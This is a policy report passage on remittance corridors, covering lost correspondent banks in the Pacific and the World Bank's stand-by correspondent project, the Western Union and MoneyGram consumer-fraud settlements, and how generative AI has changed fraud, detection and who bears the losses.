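Official studies had meanwhile found the corridors fairly safe. AUSTRAC rated the overall risk of remittances from Australia to the Pacific as low in 2017. New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs rated its own corridors medium in 2021, but judged small family transfers low-risk. But none of the six island countries that regional assessors examined between 2018 and 2023 scored above "moderate" for supervision or for the checks that banks and other firms made, and the Solomon Islands and Tonga failed the standard on identifying customers. A bank could therefore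 accept that most transfers were harmless and still distrust the institutions that received them.

### Correspondents leave

The islands' larger problem was the loss of correspondent banks. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Tide going out on Pacific banking services* (2021) reported that some Australian and New Zealand banks were choosing to reduce or withdraw their Pacific services. Between 2011 and 2022, the South Pacific lost correspondents almost twice as fast as the world as a whole.

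Figures for single countries are scarce. SWIFT gives each central bank its own country's data but bars it from sharing them, and it refused to release them for the Forum's study. The study's survey of the countries then drew only three replies, none with figures on correspondents. Islands Business (2023) reported losses from 2011 to 2022 ranging from 40 percent in Kiribati to 70 percent in the Cook Islands. It also reported that two small Tongan banks had recently lost their US dollar accounts.

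The percentages are a poor measure of risk. A country that goes from five correspondents to three has lost 40 percent of them and may lose access to a currency if one more leaves. Fiji had one of the heavier losses, but some islands with smaller losses already had very few correspondents. There is no agreed number of correspondents that a country needs.

In the World Bank's 2018 study, local banks that lost a correspondent got 30 to 60 days' notice at best. The World Bank says finding a replacement usually takes six to nine months. One bank, in a country the study does not name, approached 42 possible correspondents in the United States, Canada and Europe, and only one agreed, after six months. A bank with no other correspondent in the same currency could therefore be unable to send or receive that currency for months.

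### Shared identity checks and a Tongan voucher

Several early remedies were meant to make customers easier to check. Under a shared customer-identification scheme, one institution verifies a person's identity and stores the result, and other banks and operators consult that record instead of repeating the check. Several Pacific countries considered national schemes, and some began work on regional ones. The regional schemes were never established, partly because the countries could not align their laws on identity and data protection.

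Even a successful scheme would have lowered only part of the cost. It would have helped a Tongan bank know its customers, but a correspondent bank in New York would still have had to check the Tongan bank. In 2023 the Pacific Islands Forum concluded that the region's many initiatives might have slowed the decline in correspondent links but had not significantly strengthened them.

With help from the World Bank Group, Tonga Development Bank did make transfers cheaper by selling vouchers to customers in Australia and New Zealand. The sender pays in local dollars and the bank makes the equivalent sum available in Tonga, so no physical money crosses a border and the bank avoids currency risk. By 2024, sending $200 this way cost less than 4 percent, against a Pacific average of 9 percent. The vouchers could not fully replace correspondent banks, because they rely on a Tongan bank that can collect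 money abroad.

### Hiring a stand-by correspondent

Pacific central banks had been asking for a regional solution for nearly 20 years, according to the World Bank's *Safeguarding Financial Lifelines in the Pacific* (2025). An attempt to raise the issue with the region's economic ministers stalled in 2019. In 2021, after Australia submitted a paper, the ministers told the Pacific Islands Forum's secretariat to find a partner, and the secretariat chose the World Bank.

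The World Bank's board approved the project in August 2024, but it did not start until April 2025. The secretariat first had to recruit three key staff, write an operations manual and sign agreements with each country, and it needed a three-month extension to finish. The budget was $68 million for Fiji, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands, Samoa, Tonga, Tuvalu and Vanuatu, and rose to $77 million when the Solomon Islands joined. Each country committed $9 million from its allocation of World Bank grants and low-interest loans. Development Asia's *Update on the CBR Roadmap* (2025) explained that the Cook Islands, Nauru, Niue and Palau could not use that money, so a separate trust fund, with pledges from Japan and the United States, covers them.

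The project's first component is a correspondent of last resort. The Forum's secretariat hires a bank to assess local banks before any emergency. If a country loses its last correspondent in a key currency, or is about to, the hired bank opens accounts for the eligible local banks at short notice. The service is temporary and available only while no commercial correspondent will take over.

According to the Pacific Islands Forum's *CBR Project 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the secretariat invited bids for the service in June 2025 and received four, all from financial institutions. Three senior central bankers reviewed the scores, and three bidders went on to a "competitive dialogue", in which the secretariat negotiates with each before choosing. The winner signs a framework agreement that fixes the terms in advance, so the service can begin when a country needs it. The secretariat hoped to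 finish hiring by June 2026.

Eligibility depends on an index that scores each country's correspondent links from 0 to 10. The index needs data from local banks and operators, and by the end of 2025 only one of the four pilot countries, Samoa, had submitted its data. The criteria for admitting banks had to wait for the index, and the provider, once hired, had to vet them.

| Task | Planned | Position |
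|---|---|---|
| Framework for temporary access | In place in 2025 | Missed |
| Financial institutions reporting data on correspondents | 50% in 2025 | 0% in 2025 |
| Contract with the stand-by bank | June 2026 | Providers still under discussion in July 2026 |
| Study of a regional payments mechanism | Complete in early 2026 | Five firms invited to bid; under discussion in July 2026 |

By December 2025 the secretariat had drawn $1.4 million and used 0.6 percent of the budget, or about $400,000, mostly on setting up an office and hiring staff. It attributed the low spending to the late start. In June 2026 Baron Waqa, the Forum's secretary general, said the office was now well established and could "hopefully" start on individual countries' problems, according to PINA's *Forum expands effort to tackle Correspondent Banking challenges across Pacific* (2026). Islands Business' *Pacific leaders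 told to move on financial exclusion, not just discuss it* (2026) reported that Hilda Heine, the president of the Marshall Islands, urged governments at the same ministers' meeting to move beyond discussion. The group that oversees the regional plan met on 24 July, and PINA (2026) reported talks about providers but no signed contract.

No published figures show that the rescue has lowered prices. In early 2024, before the project began, migrants in Australia and New Zealand paid between 8.7 and 11.2 percent on average to send money to Samoa, Vanuatu and Tonga. The stand-by bank had carried no payments by the end of 2025, so it can't have caused any fall in prices up to then.

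### The Pacific Banking Forum and Australia's own banks

Australia and the United States hosted the Pacific Banking Forum in Brisbane in July 2024. It brought the islands' ministers and central banks together with the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and large banks including JP Morgan, Wells Fargo and Citibank. The general manager of the National Bank of Tuvalu described what losing a correspondent bank meant for Tuvalu. The governments promised to pursue regional solutions, including the World Bank project, according to the outcomes statement published by the Australian Treasury (2024). A second meeting followed in Washington later that year.

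The meetings helped win political support, but the countries had largely agreed on the solution before Brisbane. The Forum's secretariat and the US Treasury also signed a memorandum of understanding. The meetings and the memorandum did not by themselves give any island bank a new account, and a meeting could not oblige a global bank to offer one.

Australia has also supported particular banks. In deals made in 2024 and 2025, it guaranteed up to A$2 billion of ANZ's Pacific business for ten years, and ANZ agreed to stay in nine countries there. It also backed Commonwealth Bank's move into Nauru, which Bendigo Bank, the only bank on the island, had planned to leave. These arrangements act sooner than the World Bank's because they keep a bank and its branches in a country before it loses them. Australia pays on a guarantee only if there is a claim, so the final cost is unknown.

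### Subsidy and scale

The NZ Herald reported that the islands' tiny, remote populations offered banks little prospect of profit. A public subsidy can keep a bank in a country without making the business profitable. If the Australian guarantee ends and volumes are no higher, ANZ will again have to decide whether to stay. The World Bank's project has the same weakness, because a stand-by correspondent would depend on public money for as long as commercial banks stayed away.

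The World Bank (2024) replied that the subsidy would buy time for a "market solution based on scale and a clear business rationale". The proposed solution is the Pacific Payments Mechanism, a network of banks and other payment firms that would combine the islands' payments under common standards. The World Bank judged that correspondents had left mainly because volumes were too small, and less because of weak compliance.

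The argument for pooling depends on who does the checking. Suppose eight island banks each send 6,000 payments a year, and a correspondent earns $10 on each payment and spends $200,000 a year checking each bank. It earns $60,000 from each bank and so loses $140,000 on each. If the banks pool their payments, the correspondent earns $480,000 in total. If it then has to check only the pool, at a cost of $350,000, that leaves $130,000 for the pool to check its members, or about $16,000 a bank. The corridor covers its costs only if the pool can check its members for that amount and the correspondent trusts the results.

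Correspondents may not trust the pool. Banks in the 2018 study complained that correspondents asked about their customers' customers, and in one case about the customers of those customers, which went beyond what the FATF required. A correspondent that insisted on the same detail from every member of the pool would save little.

Permanent support could still be worth paying for if governments treated a banking link as a public service, like a ferry to an outer island. Spread over the project's six years, each country's $9 million comes to $1.5 million a year, or about $130 per person in Tuvalu and less than $2 in Fiji. That money also pays for the reforms and the feasibility study. The case is stronger for a country that would otherwise have no link than for one that would lose one of several.

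The trigger limits how much protection the stand-by service provides. A country can go from ten correspondents to one, and its banks can face higher charges, before the service becomes available. The last private correspondent may also find it easier to leave if it knows a publicly funded replacement is ready.

Local banks must meet agreed anti-money-laundering standards to use the service. A well-run bank that lost its correspondent because it sent too few payments should qualify, but one that lost its correspondent because criminals were moving fraud proceeds through its accounts could fail to qualify when it most needed help.

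## Western Union and MoneyGram: when consumer fraud ran through remittance networks, 2009–2021

The banks that withdrew from Somalia and the Pacific mostly cited money laundering, terrorist financing or commercial risk. The nearest precedent for pressure over consumer fraud is a series of US cases against Western Union, the world's largest money transfer operator, and its main competitor, MoneyGram. In four settlements between 2009 and 2018, the two companies agreed to pay $829 million. They responded by screening payments and dropping some agents, but kept their corridors open.

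### Scams paid in cash

In these scams, strangers tricked victims into sending the money themselves, which is now known as authorised fraud. Lottery scammers told people they had won a prize but had to pay taxes or fees to collect it. In the grandparent scam, a caller pretended to be a relative who had been arrested or hurt and needed money at once. This was long before software could clone the relative's voice. Romance scammers posed online as a love interest and asked for money for a visit (Jamaica Observer, 2023). Other scammers sold goods that did not exist.

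Purchase scams drew the most complaints. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, counted 146,909 complaints about online purchases, 75,543 about lotteries and 41,897 about family emergencies in Western Union's own records for 2004 to 2015. The average reported loss was about $1,300 on a purchase, $1,100 on a lottery and $1,700 on a family emergency, several times the size of an ordinary remittance.

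Cash transfers suited scammers because an agent could pay out within minutes, after which the sender could rarely recover the money. Some scammers collected it with false identification or none, and others had help from the agents who paid it out.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2017) with Western Union describes how the fraud worked. The victim sent money to an invented name and gave the scammer the transfer's ten-digit reference number. The scammer took the number to a complicit agent, who entered a false address and identification in Western Union's system, paid out the cash and kept a share. Some agents in Mexico received money from American victims and minutes later sent most of it on to Canada or elsewhere, which hid where it ended up.

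On 24 June 2011 a 90-year-old Pennsylvania woman who believed a relative was in trouble visited three Western Union agents and sent four transfers totalling $9,600. Agents in Spain and Mexico paid them out. When she reported the fraud, Western Union entered only one of the four transfers in its complaints database, so totals from that database understate even the fraud that victims reported.

### MoneyGram's three settlements

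The FTC sued MoneyGram in 2009, alleging that consumers had lost more than $84 million to fraud through its system between 2004 and 2008 and that the company had known and done little about it. MoneyGram settled for $18 million. It agreed to check new agents' backgrounds, monitor existing agents and print a fraud warning on its forms, according to Olshan's *FTC Slams MoneyGram for $18 million for Aiding Telemarketing Fraud*. It also had to investigate any location that drew two fraud complaints in 30 days.

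In November 2012 MoneyGram admitted to the Justice Department that it had criminally aided wire fraud and had failed to run an effective anti-money-laundering programme. It forfeited $100 million and signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file charges and later drop them if the company complies. It also accepted an independent monitor, as Courthouse News reported, and agreed to hold its agents worldwide to US standards.

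MoneyGram broke its deferred prosecution agreement. From April 2015 to October 2016, its system for blocking suspect payments malfunctioned, and the company stopped adding known fraudsters to its watch list. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *MoneyGram International Inc. Agrees to Extend Deferred Prosecution Agreement, Forfeits $125 Million*, it processed at least $125 million in further fraud in that period. In 2018 it forfeited the same amount, and prosecutors extended the agreement to May 2021. The extension required MoneyGram to block people named in certain complaints within two days and to ask all senders and recipients worldwide for government-issued identification.

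The FTC (2018) also alleged, and MoneyGram neither admitted nor denied, that the company often disciplined small "mom and pop" shops with high levels of fraud but was slow to act against large chains. According to the agency, MoneyGram's 2013 guidelines had investigators suspend a location only when more than 75 percent of its transactions were fraudulent. At some outlets of one chain, more than half of the transfers were fraudulent, yet MoneyGram suspended none of that chain's outlets until about May 2017.

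### Western Union, January 2017

Western Union admitted similar offences covering 2004 to 2012, a period in which its customers reported more than $500 million in fraud. In 2004 one of its security staff proposed automatically suspending any location that paid out 15 transfers reported as fraud in 120 days, but the company never adopted the rule. The Justice Department estimated that it could have led to action against more than 2,000 locations and would have stopped more than $174 million in reported losses. In 2012 a Western Union employee told a 74-year-old victim who tried to complain that there were "thousands of these complaints laying on the desk and nothing gets done".

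Sales staff, whose pay often depended on how much business an agent did, resisted closures. In May 2010 compliance staff stopped one London agent from paying out transfers from the United States, and lifted the restriction after about three weeks. In June an analyst found that the agent had paid out more reported fraud that year than any other Western Union location in the world. It was still an agent in January 2017.

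Western Union agreed to forfeit $586 million, which the government set aside to refund victims. FinCEN counted that forfeiture toward its $184 million penalty. A year later, the company paid New York's financial regulator another $60 million over the same conduct. The FTC reported that 109,000 people received $153 million in the first round of refunds, recovering their full losses.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Final Judgment* (2017), which accompanied the criminal settlement, tied most of Western Union's duties to the number of complaints.

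| What triggered the duty | What Western Union had to do |
|---|---|
| A complaint naming a recipient | Block payments to that person |
| Two complaints about a location in 30 days | Investigate within 14 days, or suspend the location until it had |
| Five complaints in 60 days that made up at least 5 percent of the location's payouts, or 15 complaints at any rate | Suspend the location at once, then investigate |
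| Evidence that a location or its staff might be complicit | End the contract |
| A country with at least 1 percent of the worldwide value of complaints | Ask for stricter identification, and hold suspicious transfers above set amounts until the sender confirmed them |

A shop that made 5,000 payouts in 60 days could face suspension over 15 complaints, a fraud rate of only 0.3 percent. The rule for countries was also crude, because it measured a country's share of all complaints and not how risky its transfers were. A country that received 10 percent of Western Union's money and 1 percent of the reported fraud would be listed permanently, even though its rate of reported fraud was a tenth of the average. But a listing led only to extra checks, and the order did not require Western Union to leave any country.

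Western Union had to refund a transfer if the sender asked before anyone had collected it, or if the company or its agent had skipped a required step, such as checking the recipient's identity. Otherwise, the victim bore the loss. Newer rules in some countries make payment firms bear more of such losses. Western Union also had to pay for an independent auditor for three years.

### Agents, limits and blocked routes

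Before 2017, Western Union restricted some routes, often in ways that protected its sales. In April 2011 it promised the FTC that it would suspend any agent in Britain, Jamaica or Nigeria whose reported frauds made up 5 percent or more of the agent's payouts in a month. After managers in Britain objected, the company instead barred certain British agents from paying out transfers sent from the United States. It did not tell the FTC until the summer of 2012.

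Americans made most of the complaints, so an agent that could no longer pay American transfers stopped attracting complaints and stayed below the 5 percent limit. It could still pay out money stolen from people in other countries, as one employee warned at the time.

Some measures were narrower. For a time, one London agent could not pay out more than £350 on a transfer from the United States or send any money to Romania or Nigeria. In Spain, staff screened some payments before agents released the cash, and some agents limited how many transfers a location could pay. A company report found that these controls reduced fraud at some locations, but complaints from Spain as a whole rose from 2,192 in 2010 to 3,710 in 2011.

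Closing agents had mixed results too. According to the FTC, 137 of Western Union's 17,710 locations in Mexico accounted for more than 80 percent of reported fraud there in 2012. Closing them would have removed fewer than 1 percent of its Mexican outlets. But after Western Union closed some British agents in early 2010, its compliance staff found that the fraud had moved to other shops in the same areas.

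From September 2012 Western Union tightened its fraud controls. It set worldwide standards for investigating agents, gave staff in eight departments the power to suspend them, and automatically blocked recipients named in complaints. It also began holding some suspicious transfers while it telephoned the sender. But enforcement was uneven. The FTC alleged that, as of October 2015, Western Union had rarely if ever ended an agent's contract for fraud in Nigeria, where the risk of fraud was particularly high.

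In at least one case a bank prompted Western Union to act, though over money laundering, not consumer fraud. Two shops in New York sent more than $1.6 billion between 2003 and 2011, almost all of it to China. At least a quarter of the transfers looked as if customers had split them up to avoid identity checks. Western Union inspected the shops about 20 times, found violations each time and kept them open. In 2011 the bank that held the shops' deposit accounts asked for their compliance records, then asked again in November. Western Union closed both shops in December, although a senior sales executive had warned that this would hurt the US–China corridor "BADLY".

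### Montego Bay, 2012 and 2017

Western Union suspended services in parts of western Jamaica for limited periods because of lottery scams. In early August 2012 it ordered its outlets in St James, the parish that includes Montego Bay, to close for at least two weeks. Stabroek News' *MoBay lockdown* (2012), reprinted from Jamaica's Gleaner newspaper, gives the number of outlets as 14, while the Jamaica Observer later reported 12. A company spokesman described the closure as a systems review.

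Customers could still collect money in the neighbouring parishes of Hanover and Trelawny. A rival, JN Money Transfer, stayed open in St James, according to Radio Jamaica News' *Remittance provider JN Money Transfer remains open in St James*.

All the outlets had reopened by 27 August. Western Union now limited transfers to and from the parish to $400, and customers had to show two forms of identification, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Western Union re-opens all St James branches* (2012). An ordinary $200 remittance was within the limit, while the average lottery-scam victim's $1,100 would have needed three transfers. The limit did more harm to families who received money rarely but in large sums, for school fees or a funeral, and the two-ID rule shut out anyone with only one.

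In July 2017 GraceKennedy Money Services, which runs Western Union's business in Jamaica, temporarily closed seven branches. Three were in Montego Bay, and two others were in Hanover and Trelawny, where customers had been able to go in 2012. This is consistent with scammers having moved to the next parish but does not prove it. The closures came six months after the FTC ordered Western Union to suspend high-fraud locations, but GraceKennedy described them as a precaution to protect legitimate customers and deter scammers (Serju, 2017).

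### Reported fraud and ordinary transfers

The measures appear to have worked. Western Union (2018) announced that reported fraud, as a share of the money its customers sent, had fallen by more than 60 percent in six years. The company had reasons to publicise that figure, which counts only fraud that victims reported, but the fall is large.

Part of the fall may only reflect scammers switching to other payment methods. The head of Jamaica's lottery scam task force told The Gleaner (2024) that his officers had not seen scammers use Western Union or MoneyGram "in a while". The scammers were using PayPal, gift cards and debit cards linked to victims' US bank accounts, and fraud against elderly Americans was still rising.

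Fraud made up a small share of the money sent through Western Union. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that the company received more than 550,000 fraud complaints worth over $630 million between 2004 and 2015. That is about $54 million a year, or roughly 7 cents for every $100 of the $80 billion it moved for consumers in 2016. Even if the true losses were ten times higher, fraud would have accounted for less than 1 percent of the money.

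Ordinary transfers continued to grow after the settlement. The company reported 4 percent more consumer transfers in the first quarter of 2018 than a year earlier, and 7 percent more revenue from them. These are worldwide totals, so transfers could still have fallen in a corridor such as Jamaica's, and the totals don't show how many people gave up or sent less.

They also leave out the inconvenience to people whose transfers went through. On 10 January 2017 Curtis Ward sent money to Jamaica through Western Union. The agent told him he had to telephone the company before it would complete the transfer. Ward (2017) wrote that the company asked whether he was paying to collect a lottery prize and how he knew the recipient. He thought the second question came close to invading his privacy, but he understood why the company asked.

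### Why the corridors stayed open

Western Union depended on remittances far more than its banks did. Consumer transfers brought in 79 percent of its revenue in early 2018, so it could not give them up to avoid a penalty the way a bank can close money transfer operators' accounts. The $586 million payment was a painful but affordable sum, a little over a tenth of the company's 2014 revenue of $5.6 billion.

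The companies also knew what they had to do, unlike the banks that had served Somali operators. The FTC specified how many complaints would trigger an investigation or a suspension, which it could do because fraud has victims who report it. A complaint identifies the recipient, the paying agent and the amount, and the operator has a record of the transfer. Transfers to armed groups rarely leave comparable evidence.

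Prosecutors also acted against the operators, which could see and stop individual payments. The operators' banks saw only bundled payments, so if prosecutors had fined them for the same fraud, their simplest defence would have been to close the operators' accounts. All of these conditions held at once, so the cases don't show whether the corridors would have stayed open without one of them.

### A small operator under the same pressure

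Western Union was spending about $200 million a year on compliance by early 2018, or at most 75 cents for each consumer transfer. If a small operator handled 50,000 transfers a year and needed $150,000 a year for two compliance staff, a complaints system and an outside auditor, compliance would cost it $3 a transfer. That may be most of what it earns on a $200 remittance.

Suspending agents would also do more harm to a small operator than to Western Union, which could close three branches in Montego Bay and send customers to the next parish. An operator with a single payout partner in a country would have to close the corridor while it investigated that partner. A few publicised frauds could raise a bank's estimate of the risk enough to make a small operator's account unprofitable. In January 2018, even Western Union still listed difficulty in keeping bank accounts, for itself or its agents,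 among the risks to its business.

A small operator may have attracted fewer scammers. Scammers needed a service that a victim in Pennsylvania could find nearby and that paid out in many countries, and a firm with a few shops serving one migrant community offered neither. Its staff would also have been more likely to notice an elderly stranger sending $2,000 to a town where she knew nobody.

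## What AI has changed in fraud, and who bears the losses

The scams that cost Western Union $586 million took a lot of labour. Someone had to phone the victim in convincing English and sound like a grandson in trouble, and someone else had to collect the cash under a false name. Generative AI, software that produces text, speech, images and video on request, now does much of that work for very little money. The extra fraud could endanger remittance corridors if it passes through them or if banks have to cover the losses.

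### Cheaper approaches, cloned voices and false identities

Whether a stranger is worth a scammer's time depends on a simple comparison:

approach the target if q × L > c

A gang profits from a scam when the chance that a target pays, multiplied by the average sum lost, exceeds the cost of the approach. Suppose a gang pays a caller $5 for each long conversation, one target in 200 pays, and those who pay lose $800 on average. Each conversation brings in an average of $4, so the gang loses $1. If software can hold the same conversation for 50 cents, the gang makes $3.50. The targets are no easier to deceive, but the gang can now afford to approach people who rarely pay or have little to lose, including many migrants who send home $200 a month.

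Clumsy English used to give many scammers away, and few could write to a Somali or Tongan family in its own language. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), a yearly count of complaints about internet crime, describes scammers using AI to generate thousands of conversations, each worded differently for its target.

Software can also copy a voice from a short recording, such as a video posted online. This makes the grandparent scam more convincing, and it could work especially well on people who send remittances. A migrant who hears her mother's voice asking for hospital fees would go to the counter she uses every month, and the operator would see a regular customer sending a plausible sum to the usual country. Western Union relies on complaints to decide when to suspend agents, so it would catch such transfers only after several victims had reported them. Faked video has worked too. In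 early 2024 an employee of an engineering company in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which his colleagues' faces and voices were faked.

Many banks and operators let customers open accounts online by sending a photograph of an identity document and a short video of their face. Software can now fake both. *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) cites a trade-press report of $300 toolkits that let criminals get past banks' security.

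False identities are useful mainly for moving money. Criminals use mule accounts to receive stolen funds and pass them on. They have usually obtained these accounts by paying or tricking real people, which is slow, and a real person can talk to the police. An account in an invented name doesn't carry that risk. According to the FATF's *Cyber-Enabled Fraud* (2026), a growing number of schemes arrange mule networks and buy accounts before the fraud begins. Britain's National Assessment Centre (2026), which analyses organised crime for the government, found that criminals were also using generative AI and ready-made fraud products, which lower the skill a newcomer needs.

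### What police counts measure

Police can count AI-enabled fraud only when victims notice the AI. City of London Police (2026), Britain's lead force for fraud, received 956 reports in the year to March 2026 in which the victim identified AI as a factor, up from 193 the year before. Losses in these reports rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Investment fraud was the largest group, and it often involved AI-generated videos of public figures endorsing a scheme.

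Part of that fivefold rise may come from victims having learned what a deepfake is. The numbers are also very small compared with the total number of scam payments. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study commissioned by Britain's payments regulator, people in Britain made about 34,700 scam payments a month over the country's main instant payment system. Either AI plays a part in very few of them or, more plausibly, most victims can't tell when it does. Someone who spent weeks chatting with a fake investment adviser has no way of knowing whether a person was typing.

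The FBI began recording AI as a factor in 2025, so its figures show no trend. That year, 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, or 2.2 percent of the total. They involved losses of $893 million, or 4.3 percent of all reported losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of this. Scams using cloned voices of relatives in distress, the kind of AI fraud most like an old remittance scam, accounted for just over $5 million.

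Losses from all investment scams exceeded $8 billion, and the FBI took the gap between the two figures to mean that many victims don't realise how far AI is involved. That may be true, but the gap could also exist because most investment scammers still rely on people rather than AI. Complaints about criminals posing as government officials are similarly ambiguous. They rose from 17,367 in 2024 to 32,424 in 2025, which is consistent with AI making impersonation cheaper, but only 260 of them mentioned AI.

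Attempts to correct for unreported cases add little. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimated the true cost of online scams and crime to Americans in 2025 at $148 billion, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud (beSpacific, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes*, 2026). Both figures are about seven times the FBI's, so the federation appears to have multiplied all reported losses by the same number. That method cannot show whether victims of AI fraud report it more or less often than other victims.

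Other official evidence concerns fraud in general. The FATF found that 156 of the 176 jurisdictions it had assessed named fraud as a major money-laundering risk, and reported that scam cases in Singapore had risen 61 percent in two years. It attributed part of the growth to AI and deepfakes but gave no count of AI cases.

Figures from companies that sell fraud protection deserve more skepticism. Jagtiani and colleagues, who include an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, rely on several of them. Their article begins its argument about AI by citing a finding that 79 percent of institutions had faced payments fraud, but the survey counted attempts as well as successes and fraud of every kind. They also report that phishing messages with a stock-market theme rose more than 300 percent, which measures messages sent, not money lost. They put the loss in the Hong Kong case at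 $3.2 million, apparently because they read the $25 million in the news report they cite as Hong Kong dollars.

The British figures also show that losses can fall while AI tools spread. Frontier Economics found that, after Britain began requiring payment firms to refund victims, the value of authorised scams over instant payments was about 21 percent lower in the year from October 2024 than in 2023. Frontier thinks AI would otherwise have pushed losses up, but could not measure by how much. Its figures leave out scams that victims took more than six months to report. These include many investment frauds, the type in which police most often see AI.

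### Automated detection and its false alarms

Banks and regulators also use AI against fraud. The Reserve Bank of India's innovation hub built MuleHunter.AI, which the central bank announced in December 2024 after a pilot with two large state-owned banks. The hub studied 19 patterns of behaviour typical of mule accounts and trained software to look for them, instead of relying only on fixed rules such as a limit on the number of daily payments. One familiar pattern is an account that receives money from many strangers and is emptied within minutes. Because the software analyses how an account behaves, it can catch one that a criminal opened with a perfect false identity.

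That approach works less well on remittances, because ordinary ones can look suspicious. A migrant may collect cash from several relatives and send it in one transfer, the recipient may withdraw it within the hour, and neither may have much banking history.

Because fraud is rare, false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose an operator handles 250,000 transfers a year averaging $200, worth $50 million in total, and 0.02 percent of that value, or $10,000, is fraudulent. If the average victim sends $1,000, ten transfers a year are fraudulent. A system that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will also stop about 2,500 legitimate transfers, so about one alert in 280 would be a real fraud. If fraud tripled, it would still be only about one in 94.

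Fraud-detection software has less data to use on international payments. The PIE task force's *Enhancing Cross-Border Payments* (2026), a report by payment companies and industry bodies convened by central banks, found that no firm sees the whole of a payment that crosses two networks, and that privacy laws keep firms from sharing data on known mules across borders. Checks made before a payment is sent are at an early stage and often raise false alarms. The group calls cross-border payments more vulnerable to fraud than domestic ones, but its main evidence is that they accounted for 71 percent of card fraud in Europe in 2023, and card fraud is a poor guide to fraud in transfers that migrants make to named relatives.

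AI can also reduce the cost of handling alerts. Jagtiani and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank that receives 800 alerts a day, about 90 percent of them false, and spends 15 minutes on each, or 200 staff hours a day. If an AI assistant grouped and summarised the cases, leaving 400 that took nine minutes each, the work would fall to 60 hours. The numbers are assumptions, and the halving of alerts is a software vendor's figure, but the example shows that AI could lower a bank's monitoring costs as well as raise them.

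Jagtiani and colleagues also want banks to slow risky payments, because AI scammers move faster than investigators. This would make remittances slower and more cumbersome, and most of the customers whose payments were held would be honest.

### Where the money goes

Stolen money often goes first to an account in the victim's own country. In 2025 the FBI tried to freeze stolen funds in 3,900 cases, and 3,574 of them involved transfers within the United States. That year an elderly house buyer in Missouri wired $1.3 million to an account named in a fake email from a title company. The account's owner was another victim, whom a scammer had told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account, and its bank managed to recall the money.

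The average sum frozen in a domestic case was about $142,000, so many of these thefts are far too large to be mistaken for remittances. But a mule with a few thousand dollars could withdraw it in cash and send it in small amounts through a money transfer operator. The FBI gives no figure for how often that happens.

Crypto accounted for $11.4 billion of the $20.9 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2025, more than any other payment route. Its share was higher in complaints that mention AI, at either 74 or 83 percent, because the FBI puts the crypto losses at $659 million in one table and $742 million in another. Much of the money goes to investment scams, many of them run from compounds in Southeast Asia. Victims also lost $389 million through crypto kiosks, machines that turn cash into cryptocurrency and are often found in shops. A scammer who would once have sent a pensioner to a Western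 Union counter can now send her to a kiosk instead, and nobody has to show identification to collect the money.

Bank payments ranked first and crypto second by value in the Federal Trade Commission's complaint data, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. The two agencies collect different complaints, but both report that bank payments and crypto carry most of the money. *Contact and Payment Methods Used for the Top Five Categories of Scams* (2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City briefing, found that crypto, payment apps and bank transfers had all become more common ways to pay scammers.

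None of these sources shows how much fraud still goes through money transfer operators. The FBI sorts payments into crypto, bank transfers and wires, cards, payment apps, gift cards, cheques and cash, so a victim who paid at a Western Union counter could reasonably have chosen "wire" or "cash".

Fraud and remittances overlap more in the countries they reach than in the channels they use. The five foreign destinations that received the most fraudulent wires from FBI complainants in 2025 were Hong Kong (1,858), Mexico (1,782), Indonesia (1,685), Vietnam (1,583) and the Philippines (1,538), according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Nigeria ranks 12th in FBI’s foreign cybercrime complaints with 1,219 reports*. Mexico, Vietnam and the Philippines are also among the main destinations for migrants' money from the United States. Hong Kong is not, and most Indonesian migrants work in Asia and the Gulf.

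Mexico receives more than $60 billion a year in remittances, nearly all from the United States. At about $400 each, that is roughly 150 million transfers, compared with 1,782 reported fraudulent wires. Even if the FBI received reports of only one in fifty fraudulent wires, honest transfers would outnumber fraudulent ones by more than 1,600 to one. A correspondent bank that ranked countries by number of fraud reports would still put Mexico near the top.

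If fraud led banks to withdraw, it would most likely be because a correspondent bank decided that a country's banks receive too much stolen money. That would hurt remittances even if scammers never used a remittance shop.

British data suggest that stricter refund rules at home can send more scam money abroad. Frontier Economics estimates that losses on international scam payments from personal accounts were stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million to £60 million by 2025. Scam payments to crypto exchanges rose from £59 million to £153 million over the same two years, though that increase began before the refund rule was final. Frontier could not say how much of either increase the rule caused, but most of the people it interviewed thought scammers were moving to payments the rule did not cover.

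### Who pays for authorised fraud

Who bears the loss from fraud usually depends on whether the customer authorised the payment. Banks in many countries must refund payments the customer did not authorise, such as those made by a thief who breaks into an account. When a scammer persuades customers to make the payment themselves, most countries leave them with the loss.

| Place | Who bears the loss | Remittances sent abroad |
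|---|---|---|
| Britain | The sending and receiving firms, half each, up to £85,000 a claim | Not covered |
| Australia | The victim, unless a bank, telecoms company or online platform broke its duties under a 2025 law | No automatic refund; money transfer operators are not in the first group of firms covered |
| Singapore | The victim; banks and telecoms companies may owe refunds only for phishing in which the scammer made the payment | Not covered if the victim sent the money |
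| European Union | Usually the victim; a reform agreed in November 2025 would refund people deceived by someone posing as their bank or payment firm | Would not cover a caller posing as a relative |
| United States | The victim; banks must refund unauthorised electronic transfers | The sender can cancel within 30 minutes if nobody has collected the money |

The American right to cancel a remittance does little for fraud victims, because a scammer can collect the money before the victim cancels. Enforcement has recovered more for victims of misconduct by remittance agents, including Western Union's.

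Britain's rule, which took effect in October 2024, goes furthest and has the best evidence behind it. The sending firm refunds the victim, usually within five working days, and recovers half from the firm that received the money. It can deduct up to £100 and can refuse a customer who was grossly careless, unless that customer was vulnerable. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) reported that by March 2026 firms had refunded £316 million, or 88 percent of the money lost in eligible cases. Of about 438,300 claims, 301,500 fell within the rule.

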